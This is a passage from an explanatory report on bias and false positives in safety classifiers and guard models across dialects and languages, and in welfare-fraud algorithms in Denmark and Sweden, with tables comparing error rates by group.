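Without guardrails, dialect changed the average harm scores of the images by less than two points. The researchers concluded that the problem arises where the system processes text. However, dialect speakers can get worse results even from a service whose filter treats them fairly. For *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) worked with dialect speakers to collect and check more than 4,200 prompts. They found that a single dialect word cut the performance of image and video generators by 32% to 48%. When they asked an image model for a man driving his "whip",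 which means a car in African American English, it misinterpreted the word.

### Adding dialect to the training data

Kim and colleagues then tried to remove the gap by changing a classifier's training data. They trained a small language model of the type behind NSFW-T on about nine tenths of their prompts and tested it on the rest, keeping all versions of a prompt in the same set. They varied the share of dialect prompts in a training set of fixed size and trained ten models for each mixture.

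| Training data | Average gap in false positive rate between dialect and standard English | Standard deviation between runs | Accuracy in the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English only | 11.5 points | 7.4 points | 68% |
| 0.5% dialect | 5.2 points | 6.8 points | 85% |
| 1% dialect | 0.1 points | 0.3 points | 99.5% |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 0.0 points | 0.0 points | 99.9% |

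Only about 40 dialect prompts, eight per dialect and 1% of the training set, were enough to nearly eliminate the average gap. When dialect made up 0.5% of the set, the researchers reduced the gap from 5.2 to 3.0 points by drawing equally from every combination of variety and label in each training step. Also giving extra weight to the worst-served group made almost no further difference. Both results varied by more than 5 points between runs, so even the larger improvement could be partly chance.

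Eight examples per dialect is surprisingly few, and the test may have been too easy. The researchers attribute the near-perfect scores to real differences between harmful and harmless content, but the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources. In the published examples, the harmless prompts read like keyword lists and the harmful ones read like sentences. A classifier trained only on standard English could have learned that keyword lists are harmless. Dialect versions that turned those lists into sentences would then look harmful, and a few counterexamples might be enough to correct the mistake. This would also explain why the gap was almost entirely in false positives rather than in detection.

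The experiment shows that a lack of dialect in the training data can create a gap. But it doesn't establish that this happened to NSFW-T, which was trained on Reddit posts, where casual English is common.

Balanced training gave each dialect prompt the same label as its standard counterpart, so the labels could not be harsher on dialect, an advantage the 2019 classifiers lacked. The tweets that Sap and colleagues studied included plenty of African American English, but crowdworkers who didn't consider the dialect were too quick to call it offensive. Adding more tweets labeled this way would probably have strengthened the bias. Balance in numbers may also be insufficient for other reasons, since it did not close the gaps between groups in Meissen and colleagues' medical images.

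Developers can also use paired texts to train a model to treat dialects equally. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, 2026) proposes training a language model to rate a writer's character the same whether a tweet is in standard English or is the matching version in African American English. This targets stereotypes about the writer, but a developer could apply the same idea to harm scores.

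Each of these remedies needs examples that resemble what people really write. GPT-5.4 wrote all the dialect prompts in the audit, for both training and testing, and no native speakers checked them. A classifier could learn GPT-5.4's version of Jamaican English and still misjudge prompts by Jamaicans. Collecting text from speakers is slower but possible on a large scale. *Going PLACES* (2026), a Google DeepMind project, used community workshops in the Global South to gather more than 26,000 examples of image generators failing, because existing safety frameworks largely assume a "Western-centric default". Developers would also need many harmless prompts from the same communities to reduce false positives.

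## Moderation models tested in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues examined whether moderation systems serve some languages worse than others. They tested five openly available systems in English, Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. One is a list of offensive words and the other four are supervised classifiers, so none is an anomaly detector.

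### Harmless look-alikes and hate without slurs

The word list, HurtLex, flags any text that contains a listed word. Its makers built it semi-automatically by translating an Italian source into more than fifty languages. The toxicity classifier gives each text a score from 0 to 1 and flags it at 0.5. The remaining three are guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a request or text is harmful. Two are versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. The third, PolyGuard, has 7 billion parameters, and its training languages include all eleven in the test.

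The test cases came from HateCheck and its multilingual successor, two public collections that native speakers wrote or validated. Each language has between 882 and 973 harmless cases that look like hate speech. They mention minority groups, quote hateful remarks to condemn them, deny a hateful claim, or swear for emphasis. The English ones also include reclaimed slurs, as in "We fought hard for queer rights." About 140 other cases per language, which the researchers call implicit hate, are hateful but contain no slurs, profanity or open insults. A system that depends on offensive vocabulary will tend to flag the harmless cases and miss the implicit hate.

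### When a low false positive rate is a bad sign

Each cell in the table gives the share of harmless cases flagged, followed by the share of implicit hate missed.

| System | English | French | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% / 61% | 21% / 74% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 42% / 54% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% / 15% | 42% / 25% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
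| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26% / 9% | 30% / 12% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 63% / 5% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The Hindi cases are in Latin letters, as people often write Hindi online. The small Qwen3Guard model barely distinguishes hateful from harmless cases in romanised Hindi. It flags 28% of the implicit hate and 23% of the harmless cases, compared with 85% and 41% in English. Its false positive rate is lower in romanised Hindi than in any other language tested, so comparing false positives alone would suggest that it treats romanised Hindi best.

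The word list is the extreme case, with no false positives in romanised Hindi because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual script, and match nothing. A filter that didn't work in Luganda might likewise not flag the pharmacist in Kampala, but it would also miss someone running a scam in Luganda, whose victims could include the pharmacist.

Two of the systems miss less hate in the languages where they flag more harmless cases. For the word list, these are the languages it covers best, and the correlation between the two error rates is −0.91. Much of the implicit hate it catches contains words such as "gay" and "black", which also cause many of its false positives. The toxicity classifier shows a similar pattern, with a correlation of −0.73, because its scores run higher in some languages than in others. Its typical score for a harmless case is 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese,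 so a single threshold of 0.5 is much stricter in Portuguese than in French.

PolyGuard breaks this pattern in Arabic, where it flags 69% of harmless cases, its highest rate in any language, and also misses more hate than in any language except romanised Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues present this as a case of both failures occurring in one language. The evidence is stronger for the missed hate, because PolyGuard's false positive rates differ between languages by no more than chance would produce. The same is true of the larger Qwen3Guard model, and of the small one if romanised Hindi is excluded. On these tests, the guard models flag harmless text far too often in every language, while the amount of hate they miss clearly varies from one language to another.

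### Ranking hate above harmless text

An operator could give each language its own threshold, but that helps only if the scores separate hateful text from harmless text. To measure this, the researchers used AUC, which shows how reliably a system ranks hateful cases above harmless ones, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a system can't improve it by flagging more or less.

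They compared the systems with the native speakers who had labeled the cases when the collections were built. An annotator gives a yes-or-no answer, not a score, so the researchers calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases caught and the share of harmless cases passed. This equals AUC for yes-or-no decisions, and 0.5 is again chance. The word list doesn't produce scores either, so its figures are also balanced accuracy. The column for the other nine languages shows a simple average.

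| | Nine other languages | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native-speaker annotators | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The two larger guard models are much better than the small one in nine languages, but hardly better in Arabic and no better in romanised Hindi. An average over all eleven languages would show a clear improvement and hide the fact that two groups of speakers had gained almost nothing. Native speakers separate the cases in those two languages well, so the cases aren't unusually obscure. The toxicity classifier also does better in romanised Hindi than any of the guard models, so software can handle it better than they do.

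Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 performed reliably worse than the annotators. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the annotators had called 55% of the supposedly harmless cases hateful. Some of the "false positives" in French may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as hate. The English standard is unusually strict because the English collection includes only cases on which most annotators agreed with the official label.

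### How far the error rates carry over

The harmless cases were hard by design, so PolyGuard's 61% flag rate shouldn't be expected to apply to ordinary English messages. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of PolyGuard on prompts about Southeast Asian topics such as festivals, landmarks and public figures. The model flagged about 1% of the clearly safe English prompts.

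The guard models were also built for a different task: judging requests to an AI model under a broad safety policy. The test gave them isolated statements, many of which were not requests. Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", which the researchers counted as unflagged. If they had counted it as flagged, the small model would have flagged 78–85% of harmless cases in ten languages.

Comparisons between languages also need some caution because the cases aren't translations of each other, so one language's set may be harder. The implicit hate cases in each language come from only about twenty sentence templates. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so it may have been in the learned systems' training data, which would inflate their results.

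All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that builds systems for detecting harmful behavior online. One founded it, another is a co-founder and its chief scientific officer, and the third is a senior adviser. They argue that moderation should look at what a message does, such as asking a child to keep a secret, instead of which words it contains, and Tuteliq works on systems of that kind. They disclosed the connection and tested none of the company's products. Their results are evidence that existing systems handle these cases badly, but the researchers didn't test whether a behavior-based system would do better.

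### The same prompt in two languages

Tasawong and colleagues avoided unmatched cases by having professional translators put the same prompts into seven Southeast Asian languages. The prompts in this part of the study asked for content about things people should not do in a given country, and local annotators decided which requests were harmful. The table shows how often each system flagged the requests they did not consider harmful, averaged over the seven countries.

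| System | Prompts in English | Same prompts in the local language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 10% | 44% |
| PolyGuard | 50% | 61% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 10% | 18% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 10% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Some of the averages hide much larger changes. Llama Guard 4 flagged 11% of the Singaporean prompts in English and 90% in Tamil. PolyGuard's rate on prompts about Myanmar rose from 56% in English to 81% in Burmese, but its rate on prompts about Thailand hardly changed. OpenAI's service missed most of the harmful prompts in English and nearly all of them in translation, though it looks excellent if those prompts are left out.

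This is better evidence of a language effect on false positives than the eleven-language study provides, because the content stays the same. Some of the flagged prompts were not plainly innocent, though. When the annotators reached no clear majority, as with some requests to criticize Thailand's royal family, the researchers labeled the prompt "sensitive" and counted it as harmless. An operator might reasonably want to review such requests, but it would be hard to justify reviewing mainly the ones in Tamil.

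### How a guard model can learn to fear a script

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the developers' own account of an openly available guard model, describes how a false positive gap of this kind arose. An early design translated only the harmful half of the English training data, so the model's baseline for harmless text was entirely English. The model learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of harm, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers then translated harmless prompts as well, including ones that share a subject and vocabulary with harmful requests.

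That reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the developers' own test, the smaller released model flagged 22% of safe prompts in English, 23% in languages that use Arabic script and 16% in European languages, but 69% in the Indic group and 63% in the Southeast Asian group. It missed few harmful prompts in any group. A larger version still flagged 61% of safe prompts in the Indic group and 53% in the Southeast Asian group. The published averages match a test in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one, so the figures for those two groups may each rest on a single language.

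The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples in the two groups, but their figures don't support this very well. Harmful prompts made up 29% of the Indic data and 30% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25% of the data in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the model had a false positive rate of 23%. As with the medical images that Meissen and colleagues studied, the proportions in the training data don't fully explain which groups fare badly. A successor, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), flagged 6% of harmless texts and missed 8% of harmful ones on average across 17 languages. But it classifies an AI model's replies, so its results don't show that the developers have fixed the problem with users' requests.

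### Tests that reach a different result

Gaps between languages are much smaller in other tests. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that the F1 scores of Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard varied by only about four to eight points across languages. The prompts were mostly translated from English and were closer to the guard models' intended use. F1 combines precision and detection rate, so it could hide a difference in false positives, but it would be unlikely to hide a gap as wide as the one between English and romanised Hindi on implicit hate. Translated requests for plainly harmful help are probably easier to recognize in an unfamiliar language than a hateful remark without offensive words.

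Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, found the opposite kind of error. They wrote prompts in 13 language settings from the rules in regional AI regulations and policy documents, disguising the harmful ones as professional or bureaucratic inquiries. PolyGuard flagged 2% of the harmless prompts and missed 79% of the harmful ones. Three versions of Qwen3Guard flagged at most 2% of the harmless prompts and missed about 95% of the harmful ones. The researchers were also introducing a rival guard model trained on the same kind of data, and their main results pool the languages, so they don't show which languages' speakers fare worst. Still, the same guard model can flag far too many harmless prompts on one test and miss most of the harmful ones on another, so a false positive rate means little without a description of the harmless prompts used to measure it.

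The labels in such tests can also be wrong. *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025) examined five safety classifiers across 18 languages for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. One widely used set of "harmful" prompts included "Who are the people getting married?" A classifier that correctly passes this question is counted as missing harm, which inflates the figures for missed harm. The figures for false positives seem more reliable. When HaloGuard's developers reviewed their model's errors on English tests, they judged 77% of the apparent misses to be labeling mistakes, but only 3% of the apparent false positives. Vajjala also found that the two best classifiers, both versions of IBM's Granite Guardian, tended to flag safe prompts as harmful, and that the gap between their accuracy on safe and unsafe prompts was widest in languages such as Swahili, Thai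 and Hindi.

The most encouraging results come from large general-purpose models used as moderators. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages with harmless and harmful prompts built around the same local situations. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other guard models tended to flag harmless ones. Commercial models from companies such as OpenAI and Google made far fewer errors of both kinds, though DeepSeek's did noticeably worse in African languages than in English. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) likewise found that translating a user's request hardly affected the leading models, but made some mid-sized models block up to five percentage points more of an AI agent's harmless actions.

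Large models are expensive to run on every message, so many operators will still want a small one. Azime and colleagues trained a classifier with 270 million parameters on prompts in English and African languages, and it performed about as well as some models up to thirty times its size. It was still less accurate in the African languages than in English, and Luganda was not among the ten they tested.

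## Denmark's search for unusual households

Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), a Danish benefits agency, uses a true anomaly detector called "Really Single", unlike most of the moderation systems in the language tests, which learned from examples that people had labeled. It looks for pensioners and parents who may be hiding a partner by finding claimants whose homes and families differ from a baseline of other claimants' homes and families. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024), which draws on interviews with officials and partly redacted documents.

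### From register to investigation

The Danish government set up UDK in 2012 to centralize payments that municipalities had previously made. In 2021 UDK paid out about 241 billion kroner to 2.4 million people, roughly half of the country's adults. A company called ATP runs the payments and fraud checks for UDK. Their Joint Data Unit merges public registers of residence, citizenship, birthplace, family, housing, income, tax and health, covering both claimants and the people who live with them.

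UDK reportedly had about 60 algorithms in 2019. Amnesty obtained documents on four.

| Model | What it looks for | Kind of system | Known inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really Single | Single claimants who may have a partner | Anomaly detector | Income, marital status, past cohabitation, time in the area and country, size of home, "regional contact", time since a new child's father was single |
| Model Abroad | Claimants who may have left Denmark without saying so | Supervised classifier | Entry and exit, citizenship, unknown spouse, income, property, bank account, "advance information" |
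| Fictitious Employment | Sham jobs behind maternity claims | Supervised classifier, based on about 30 known frauds | Length of contract, pay rises before leave, family ownership of the employer and others |
| Unusual Sickness Absence | Odd patterns of sick leave | Anomaly detector based on clustering | Too heavily redacted to list |

Danish benefit checks have three steps. Caseworkers first decide whether an applicant is entitled to the benefit, then carry out routine follow-ups on some cases. The models are used in the third step, an in-depth check of cases that have raised a question, so everyone they score has already qualified. They produce an *undringsliste*, which Amnesty translates as "wonderlist". Fraud investigators at UDK or the municipality work through this list, along with tips from neighbors, the police and other authorities.

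### Looking for a hidden partner

Single parents and single pensioners in Denmark can receive extra payments, so some claimants have a reason to conceal a partner. No register records whether two unmarried people are a couple, so Really Single relies on indirect signs. It is an isolation forest, like one of the detectors Ding and colleagues tested.

UDK redacted many of the inputs and the details of how it calculates others. Amnesty couldn't establish what "regional contact" measures, for example. But the documents include a chart of SHAP values, which estimate how much each input influences a model's output. Two inputs that appear to matter a great deal are a "housing score", based on floor area and number of rooms, and a "rel atypical resident score", whose construction is unknown.

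The model compares claimants with most other claimants, so it appears to use a pooled baseline. Amnesty inferred that the model is likely to pick out people who live alone in large homes and people who live with many others in small ones. The first group fits the theory of a hidden partner, who might live there without registering, but the second is harder to connect with it. UDK officials told Amnesty that an address with "far too many residents" for its size was a sign of fraud, and gave the example of 20 adults registered in a two-room flat. Some of those adults may well live elsewhere, but a model that measures rarity will also raise the score of a large family that really does live in a small flat.

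Errors in the registers can have the same effect. UDK officials acknowledged many mistakes in the buildings register, which often goes out of date because it relies on people to report changes. An unreported extension would make a home look more crowded than it is.

### A grandmother in a three-room flat

A hypothetical widow from Pakistan lives in a three-room flat with her son, his wife and their three children, and receives the pension supplement for single people. UDK's guidelines describe cohabitation as sharing a household, and its financial and practical advantages, with someone the claimant could marry. By this definition the widow is single, because she can't marry her son and his wife is already married.

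Living in an extended family is rare among Danish pensioners in general but not among those from Pakistan. Amnesty cites a 2022 study in which 3% of older people from the Danish majority lived in extended families, compared with 14% of older Arabs, 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. At these rates, a baseline of 100,000 majority pensioners and 1,000 from Pakistan would include 3,410 people living in extended families, or 3.4% of the total.

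An isolation forest would turn that rarity into a score roughly as follows. It draws a small sample of claimants, picks an input at random, and cuts the sample at a random point between that input's lowest and highest values. Suppose the input is residents per room, and the widow's home has 2 while everyone else's in the sample has between 0.2 and 1. The first cut has a 1/1.8, or 56%, chance of falling between 1 and 2 and separating her from the others. A pensioner with 0.5 residents per room will usually take many more cuts to separate, because many others have slightly higher or lower values. If the sample contains several crowded households, one cut may split them off as a group, and a few more will then isolate the widow. The forest repeats this with many samples and gives her a high anomaly score if the average number of cuts is low.

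The household hasn't changed since a caseworker approved the supplement at the first step. It becomes suspicious at the third step, when the model scores it for rarity and the score passes the threshold for the list. Whether UDK's model would flag this household depends on inputs, weights and a threshold that UDK hasn't disclosed.

An investigator might see at once that the widow lives with her son and close the case. Otherwise, she may have to prove that she is single. An official at the Dane Age Association, which represents older people, told Amnesty that UDK had asked pensioners how much time they spent with someone, whether they ate together every day and whether they did practical tasks for each other. The official suggested that electricity or water use could help show that someone lives alone, but the widow's bills would show a household of six. UDK's guidelines set no fixed boundary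 between single and cohabiting, and two people can count as cohabiting without being in a relationship. If her late husband's unmarried brother moved in, the widow's status would be much less clear.

A couple who live apart because of a disability can face the opposite problem. One pensioner told Amnesty that his municipality had questioned his marriage of 46 years because his wife lived in a nursing home, and that he had to sign a letter saying they did not intend to divorce. Amnesty does not attribute this letter to Really Single. A former head of a citizens' service described how, before UDK existed, staff investigated a divorced couple who had separate flats in the same building, shared an old car and ate together twice a week. Officials had firm ideas about normal households long before they had a model, so switching the model off wouldn't remove the norm. But the model lets UDK apply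 a norm to far more people than investigators could consider one by one.

### Ties to other countries

Model Abroad looks for people who have moved away but still collect Danish benefits. Agreements within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) make moves between its members fairly simple to check, and the model concentrates on ties to countries outside it. The model is a supervised system that combines Naive Bayes and random forests, not an anomaly detector, but it also judges claimants against each other. It scores the strength of a person's ties to each country, and what counts as "medium" or "high" depends on other claimants' ties. If UDK sets the cutoffs by rank, some people will always have "high" ties, even if hardly anyone has left the country.

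Naive Bayes could also exaggerate the evidence against migrants. It starts with the overall odds of the outcome it predicts and multiplies them by a factor for each input, as though the inputs were unrelated. If foreign citizenship, property abroad and a foreign bank account each doubled the odds, a claimant with all three would have eight times the starting odds. But people often have all three because they migrated. If the three always occurred together, the odds should only double once. The pharmacist's language, location and hours raised the same problem. Random forests, which average many decision trees, cope better with overlapping inputs, but Amnesty does not report how UDK combines the two methods.

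According to the documents, UDK uses the foreign affiliation score to decide which groups of cases to search first, not to identify fraud directly. It gives priority to people with medium or high ties outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty calls this a de facto indicator of fraud, which seems right, because a claimant with stronger ties to Pakistan would be more likely to face an investigation than one with an otherwise identical record.

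UDK tested the model on past investigations to see where such ties coincided with known fraud. A strong correlation would be a reason to use the score, but past investigations are not a random sample of claimants.

### Discrimination argued from design

Amnesty bases its case against the models on how they work. Really Single looks for statistical outliers, and migrants, people with disabilities, older people and people on low incomes are more likely to have unusual households, some because they can't afford a home of their own. Amnesty concludes that this seemingly neutral rule risks indirect discrimination. It considers Model Abroad worse because using citizenship discriminates directly. In GIJN's *How We Did It*, an article for investigative journalists, Amnesty's research team also lists parents with more than two children among those at risk.

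UDK rejected the claim that discriminatory structures are built into the models, but didn't explain why. It said no algorithm makes a decision to a citizen's detriment, because a caseworker must review each case first. It also defended its use of citizenship on the grounds that it is not sensitive personal information, according to a press release from Amnesty International (2024). Caseworker review is a safeguard against wrongly stopping a payment, but not against a needless investigation, which is already part of the false-positive burden. The safeguard is also hard for claimants to test, because Danish law doesn't require authorities to tell people that an algorithm selected them, so they may not know there is a model to challenge.

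Neither side has published error rates by group. Amnesty asked UDK for a joint audit, code and data, and figures on the backgrounds and risk ratings of the people the models score. UDK refused the audit and the code, saying the data was sensitive and details of the models would help fraudsters. Asked for the figures, it said it did not hold the demographic data and continually overwrote its lists of high-risk cases.

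The second explanation is more worrying because it suggests that UDK can't check its past flags for bias either. Deleting the lists protects claimants' privacy, but UDK could presumably count flags by group before deleting the names, since the registers it merges include citizenship and place of birth. Amnesty argued that UDK should keep such totals.

UDK released one performance figure: in 2023, 54% of the Really Single cases its control unit opened turned out to be legitimate. Precision among opened cases was therefore at most 46%, far better than the 0.9% in the example of an AI service with few abusers. UDK evidently isn't opening cases at random from a population in which fraud is rare. But 54% is not a false positive rate, which would require the number of legitimate claimants the model scored. It also doesn't show who the legitimate claimants in the opened cases were. Among 1,000 opened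 cases, the 540 legitimate ones could be spread evenly across the population, or half of them could belong to a group that makes up 5% of claimants.

Experiments give some support to Amnesty's reasoning. In simulations by Ding and colleagues, isolation forests flagged harmless members of a group more often when the group became small. But this pattern may not hold elsewhere, since filters for image prompts did not always flag the most unusual dialects most often. Amnesty has shown that Really Single could plausibly flag minorities more often, but not that it does, or by how much. Measured error rates exist for benefit checks in other countries.

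An earlier Danish case shows that access can lead to change. A model for predicting long-term unemployment used a variable called "origin", which a journalist working with academics at the University of Copenhagen found discriminatory. The authorities dropped it after a public debate in 2019.

### Is it social scoring?

The EU's AI Act bans some forms of social scoring, in which an AI system rates people by their behavior or personal characteristics and the rating leads to unfair treatment. Amnesty argues that UDK's models fall under the ban because they use data collected for other purposes to rate how likely people are to commit fraud, and expose those people to investigation. It wants UDK to stop using the models until UDK can show that the ban doesn't cover them. UDK replied that its controls have a clearly defined purpose, are proportionate, aim to ensure correct payments and comply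 with EU and Danish law. Amnesty complained that UDK supplied no detailed evidence for these claims. In December 2024 a written question in the European Parliament asked the European Commission whether the system complied with the Act.

Danish guidance has since made the dispute easier to analyze. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der foretager social bedømmelse* (2025), from the country's Agency for Digital Government, sets out five conditions and says that a system breaks the ban only if it meets all of them:

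1. Someone markets, deploys or uses the AI system in the EU.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people.
3. It does so over a period of time, not from a single snapshot.
4. It relies on social behavior or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
5. The result is harmful treatment that is either unrelated to the context in which the data arose or unjustified or disproportionate.

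UDK's models probably meet the first, second and fourth conditions, and repeated checks on existing claimants could meet the third. The argument is mainly about the fifth. UDK's point about caseworkers doesn't settle it because, under the guidance, the ban still applies when a person makes the final decision if the AI rating plays a significant part. One of the guidance's fictional examples is a tax authority that uses irrelevant facts about people's shopping and holidays to select them for extra checks, so being selected for a check can evidently count as harmful treatment.

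The relevance of the inputs and the proportionality of the consequences therefore matter most. Another fictional example is a system that looks for housing-benefit fraud using irrelevant indicators, including family relationships, and causes people to lose support without good reason. Really Single seems similar, though family relationships are plainly relevant to whether someone is single. UDK would find it harder to defend an input that measures only how unusual a household is. For Model Abroad, border crossings are relevant to whether someone has left Denmark, while citizenship is much weaker evidence. The guidance doesn't mention UDK, and these examples suggest the answer could differ from one model to another.

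UDK may eventually have to give a regulator the evidence it withheld from Amnesty. The guidance makes operators responsible for documenting that their data is relevant and that they treat people fairly, and regulators can demand to see how a system works. The Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) enforces the social-scoring ban in Denmark, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. Its *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced the end of its first inspections for banned AI practices, which included the telemarketing industry. No ruling on UDK's models by a Danish court or regulator appears to be public.

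If the models are not social scoring, Amnesty considers them "high-risk" systems, which the Act allows subject to rules on risk management and transparency. Amnesty wrote in 2024 that those rules would not apply to UDK until August 2030.

Scrutiny of public-sector AI in Denmark is growing, but so is official support for using it. Computerworld's *Disse offentlige myndigheders brug af AI er kommet under lup* (2026) reports that the data protection authority is examining how two public bodies use AI, including its effects on data protection and employees' rights. The article's summary does not name the two bodies. A draft law would make it easier for public bodies to use AI on citizens' data and to support casework. Critics quoted in Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026) say the draft does not set clear enough requirements for keeping people in control, the safeguard UDK relies on to defend its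 models.

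## Benefit checks in Sweden and Britain, measured by group

Sweden and Britain have both used models to choose which benefit claims to check. These models estimate how likely a claim is to be wrong or fraudulent, so neither is a pure anomaly detector like Denmark's search for unusual households. The British model is a supervised classifier, while the Swedish agency has kept its model's workings secret. Both are useful evidence because there are figures on how they treated different groups. UDK has never published such figures for its own models.

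### A random sample in Sweden

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, pays temporary parental benefit to people who miss work to look after a sick child. It used a machine-learning model to score applicants and investigated those with high scores. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet spent three years asking for information about the model. The agency refused almost every request, and once claimed that some figures were confidential even though it had already published them in its annual reports.

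The journalists eventually got data from the ISF, which supervises the agency. In 2018 the ISF had concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally, a finding the agency rejected. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes the data, which covers 6,129 people the agency investigated in 2017 and records whether investigators found a mistake in each application. The model had selected 5,082 of these people, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

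The cases that the model selected can show its precision but not its false positive rate, and UDK's figure for Really Single has the same limit. The random sample makes it possible to estimate the false positive rate. Men made up 43.94% of the sample, so Lighthouse Reports estimated that 429,614 of the year's 977,730 applicants were men. Multiplying that number by the share of men in the sample who made no mistake gives an estimate of how many men applied without making one. Dividing the number of men who made no mistake but were selected by the model by that estimate gives the false positive rate for men. The same steps work for any other group in the data.

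A sample of 1,047 is small, but false positive rates are not very sensitive to errors in it. If 75% of a group were harmless instead of an estimated 80%, the group's false positive rate would be about 7% higher than calculated. The detection rate is more sensitive because it depends on the number of people with mistakes. That number would be a quarter larger than estimated, making the detection rate a fifth lower. Both calculations assume that the agency scored every applicant and that investigators were equally good at finding mistakes in every group.

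"Harmless" here means investigators found no mistake. The data doesn't distinguish fraud from honest errors, so flagging a parent who entered the wrong date counts as correct. The false positive rates therefore leave out some honest people who were investigated.

The agency's estimates of fraud blur the same distinction. In a random sample, its caseworkers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of applications. The agency classed every application with two or more such days as fraud, without investigating whether the parent had intended it. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraud. With a cutoff of four days, just over 6% would have. Prosecutors' results also give little support to a high estimate. The agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds involving this benefit in 2022 and referred 1,686 to the police. The next year, prosecutors reported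 outcomes in 1,054 cases, of which 166 ended in convictions and 83 in plea bargains.

### Flagged more often, and more accurately

Lighthouse Reports compared the groups on several measures. In the table, a figure of 2 means the first group's rate was twice the second group's.

| Groups compared | Share selected by the model | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
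| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a university degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

"Foreign background" is a category from Sweden's statistics office. It covers people born abroad and people whose parents were both born abroad.

Women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, but the model selected them more often, wrongly flagged more of those who had made no mistakes, and was slightly less precise when it flagged women.

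The measures give conflicting results for people of foreign background. Harmless applicants in this group were flagged 2.4 times as often as other harmless applicants, but flags on people in the group were correct 1.2 times as often as flags on others. An invented example with the same two ratios shows how this can happen.

| | Swedish background | Foreign background |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
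| Applicants with a mistake | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Applicants without a mistake | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Flagged, with a mistake | 40 | 126 |
| Flagged, without a mistake | 40 | 84 |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Detection rate | 2% | 4.2% |
| Precision | 50% | 60% |

The model in the example flags far more people of foreign background, and the extra flags include many correct ones as well as many wrong ones. The measures are linked by an equation:

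correct flags / wrong flags = (detection rate / false positive rate) × (people with mistakes / people without)

This gives 4 × 0.25 = 1 correct flag for each wrong one among applicants of Swedish background, and 3.5 × 0.43 = 1.5 among those of foreign background. The model is slightly worse at separating mistakes from correct applications in the second group, but its precision is higher there because mistakes are more common.

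The equation also implies that when two groups make mistakes at different rates, an imperfect model can't have equal detection rates, equal false positive rates and equal precision for both. Suppose an agency gave both groups the Swedish group's detection rate and false positive rate. It would flag 60 people with mistakes and 35 without in the foreign group, so precision would be 63% there and 50% in the Swedish group.

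The choice of measure can reverse the remedy. Equalizing false positive rates would mean flagging fewer people of foreign background, while equalizing precision (60% for that group, 50% for others) would suggest checking more of them, since lowering the threshold for a group usually lowers its precision. The same disagreement followed the news organization ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. ProPublica objected that black defendants were more likely to be wrongly labeled future criminals, and Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected that measure of bias.

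Precision matters to an agency with a limited number of investigators, but the false positive rate better measures the burden on harmless people. A parent who has done nothing wrong is no better off because other people with a foreign background were correctly flagged. Still, a gap in false positive rates does not prove that a model is badly made. If one group makes more mistakes, more of its harmless members will tend to resemble people who made them, so even a good risk score will flag those members more often.

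Lighthouse Reports therefore also checked whether each group's share of the flags matched its share of the mistakes in the random sample. Women, people of foreign background, people without a degree and people on lower incomes all made up a larger share of the flags than of the mistakes. In the invented example, applicants of foreign background make 60% of the mistakes but receive 72% of the flags. Lighthouse's finding weakens the defense that the model merely reflected who made mistakes, but doesn't rule it out. The real model selected only about one applicant in 190, and with a threshold that strict, a modest difference in typical risk can become a large difference in flags.

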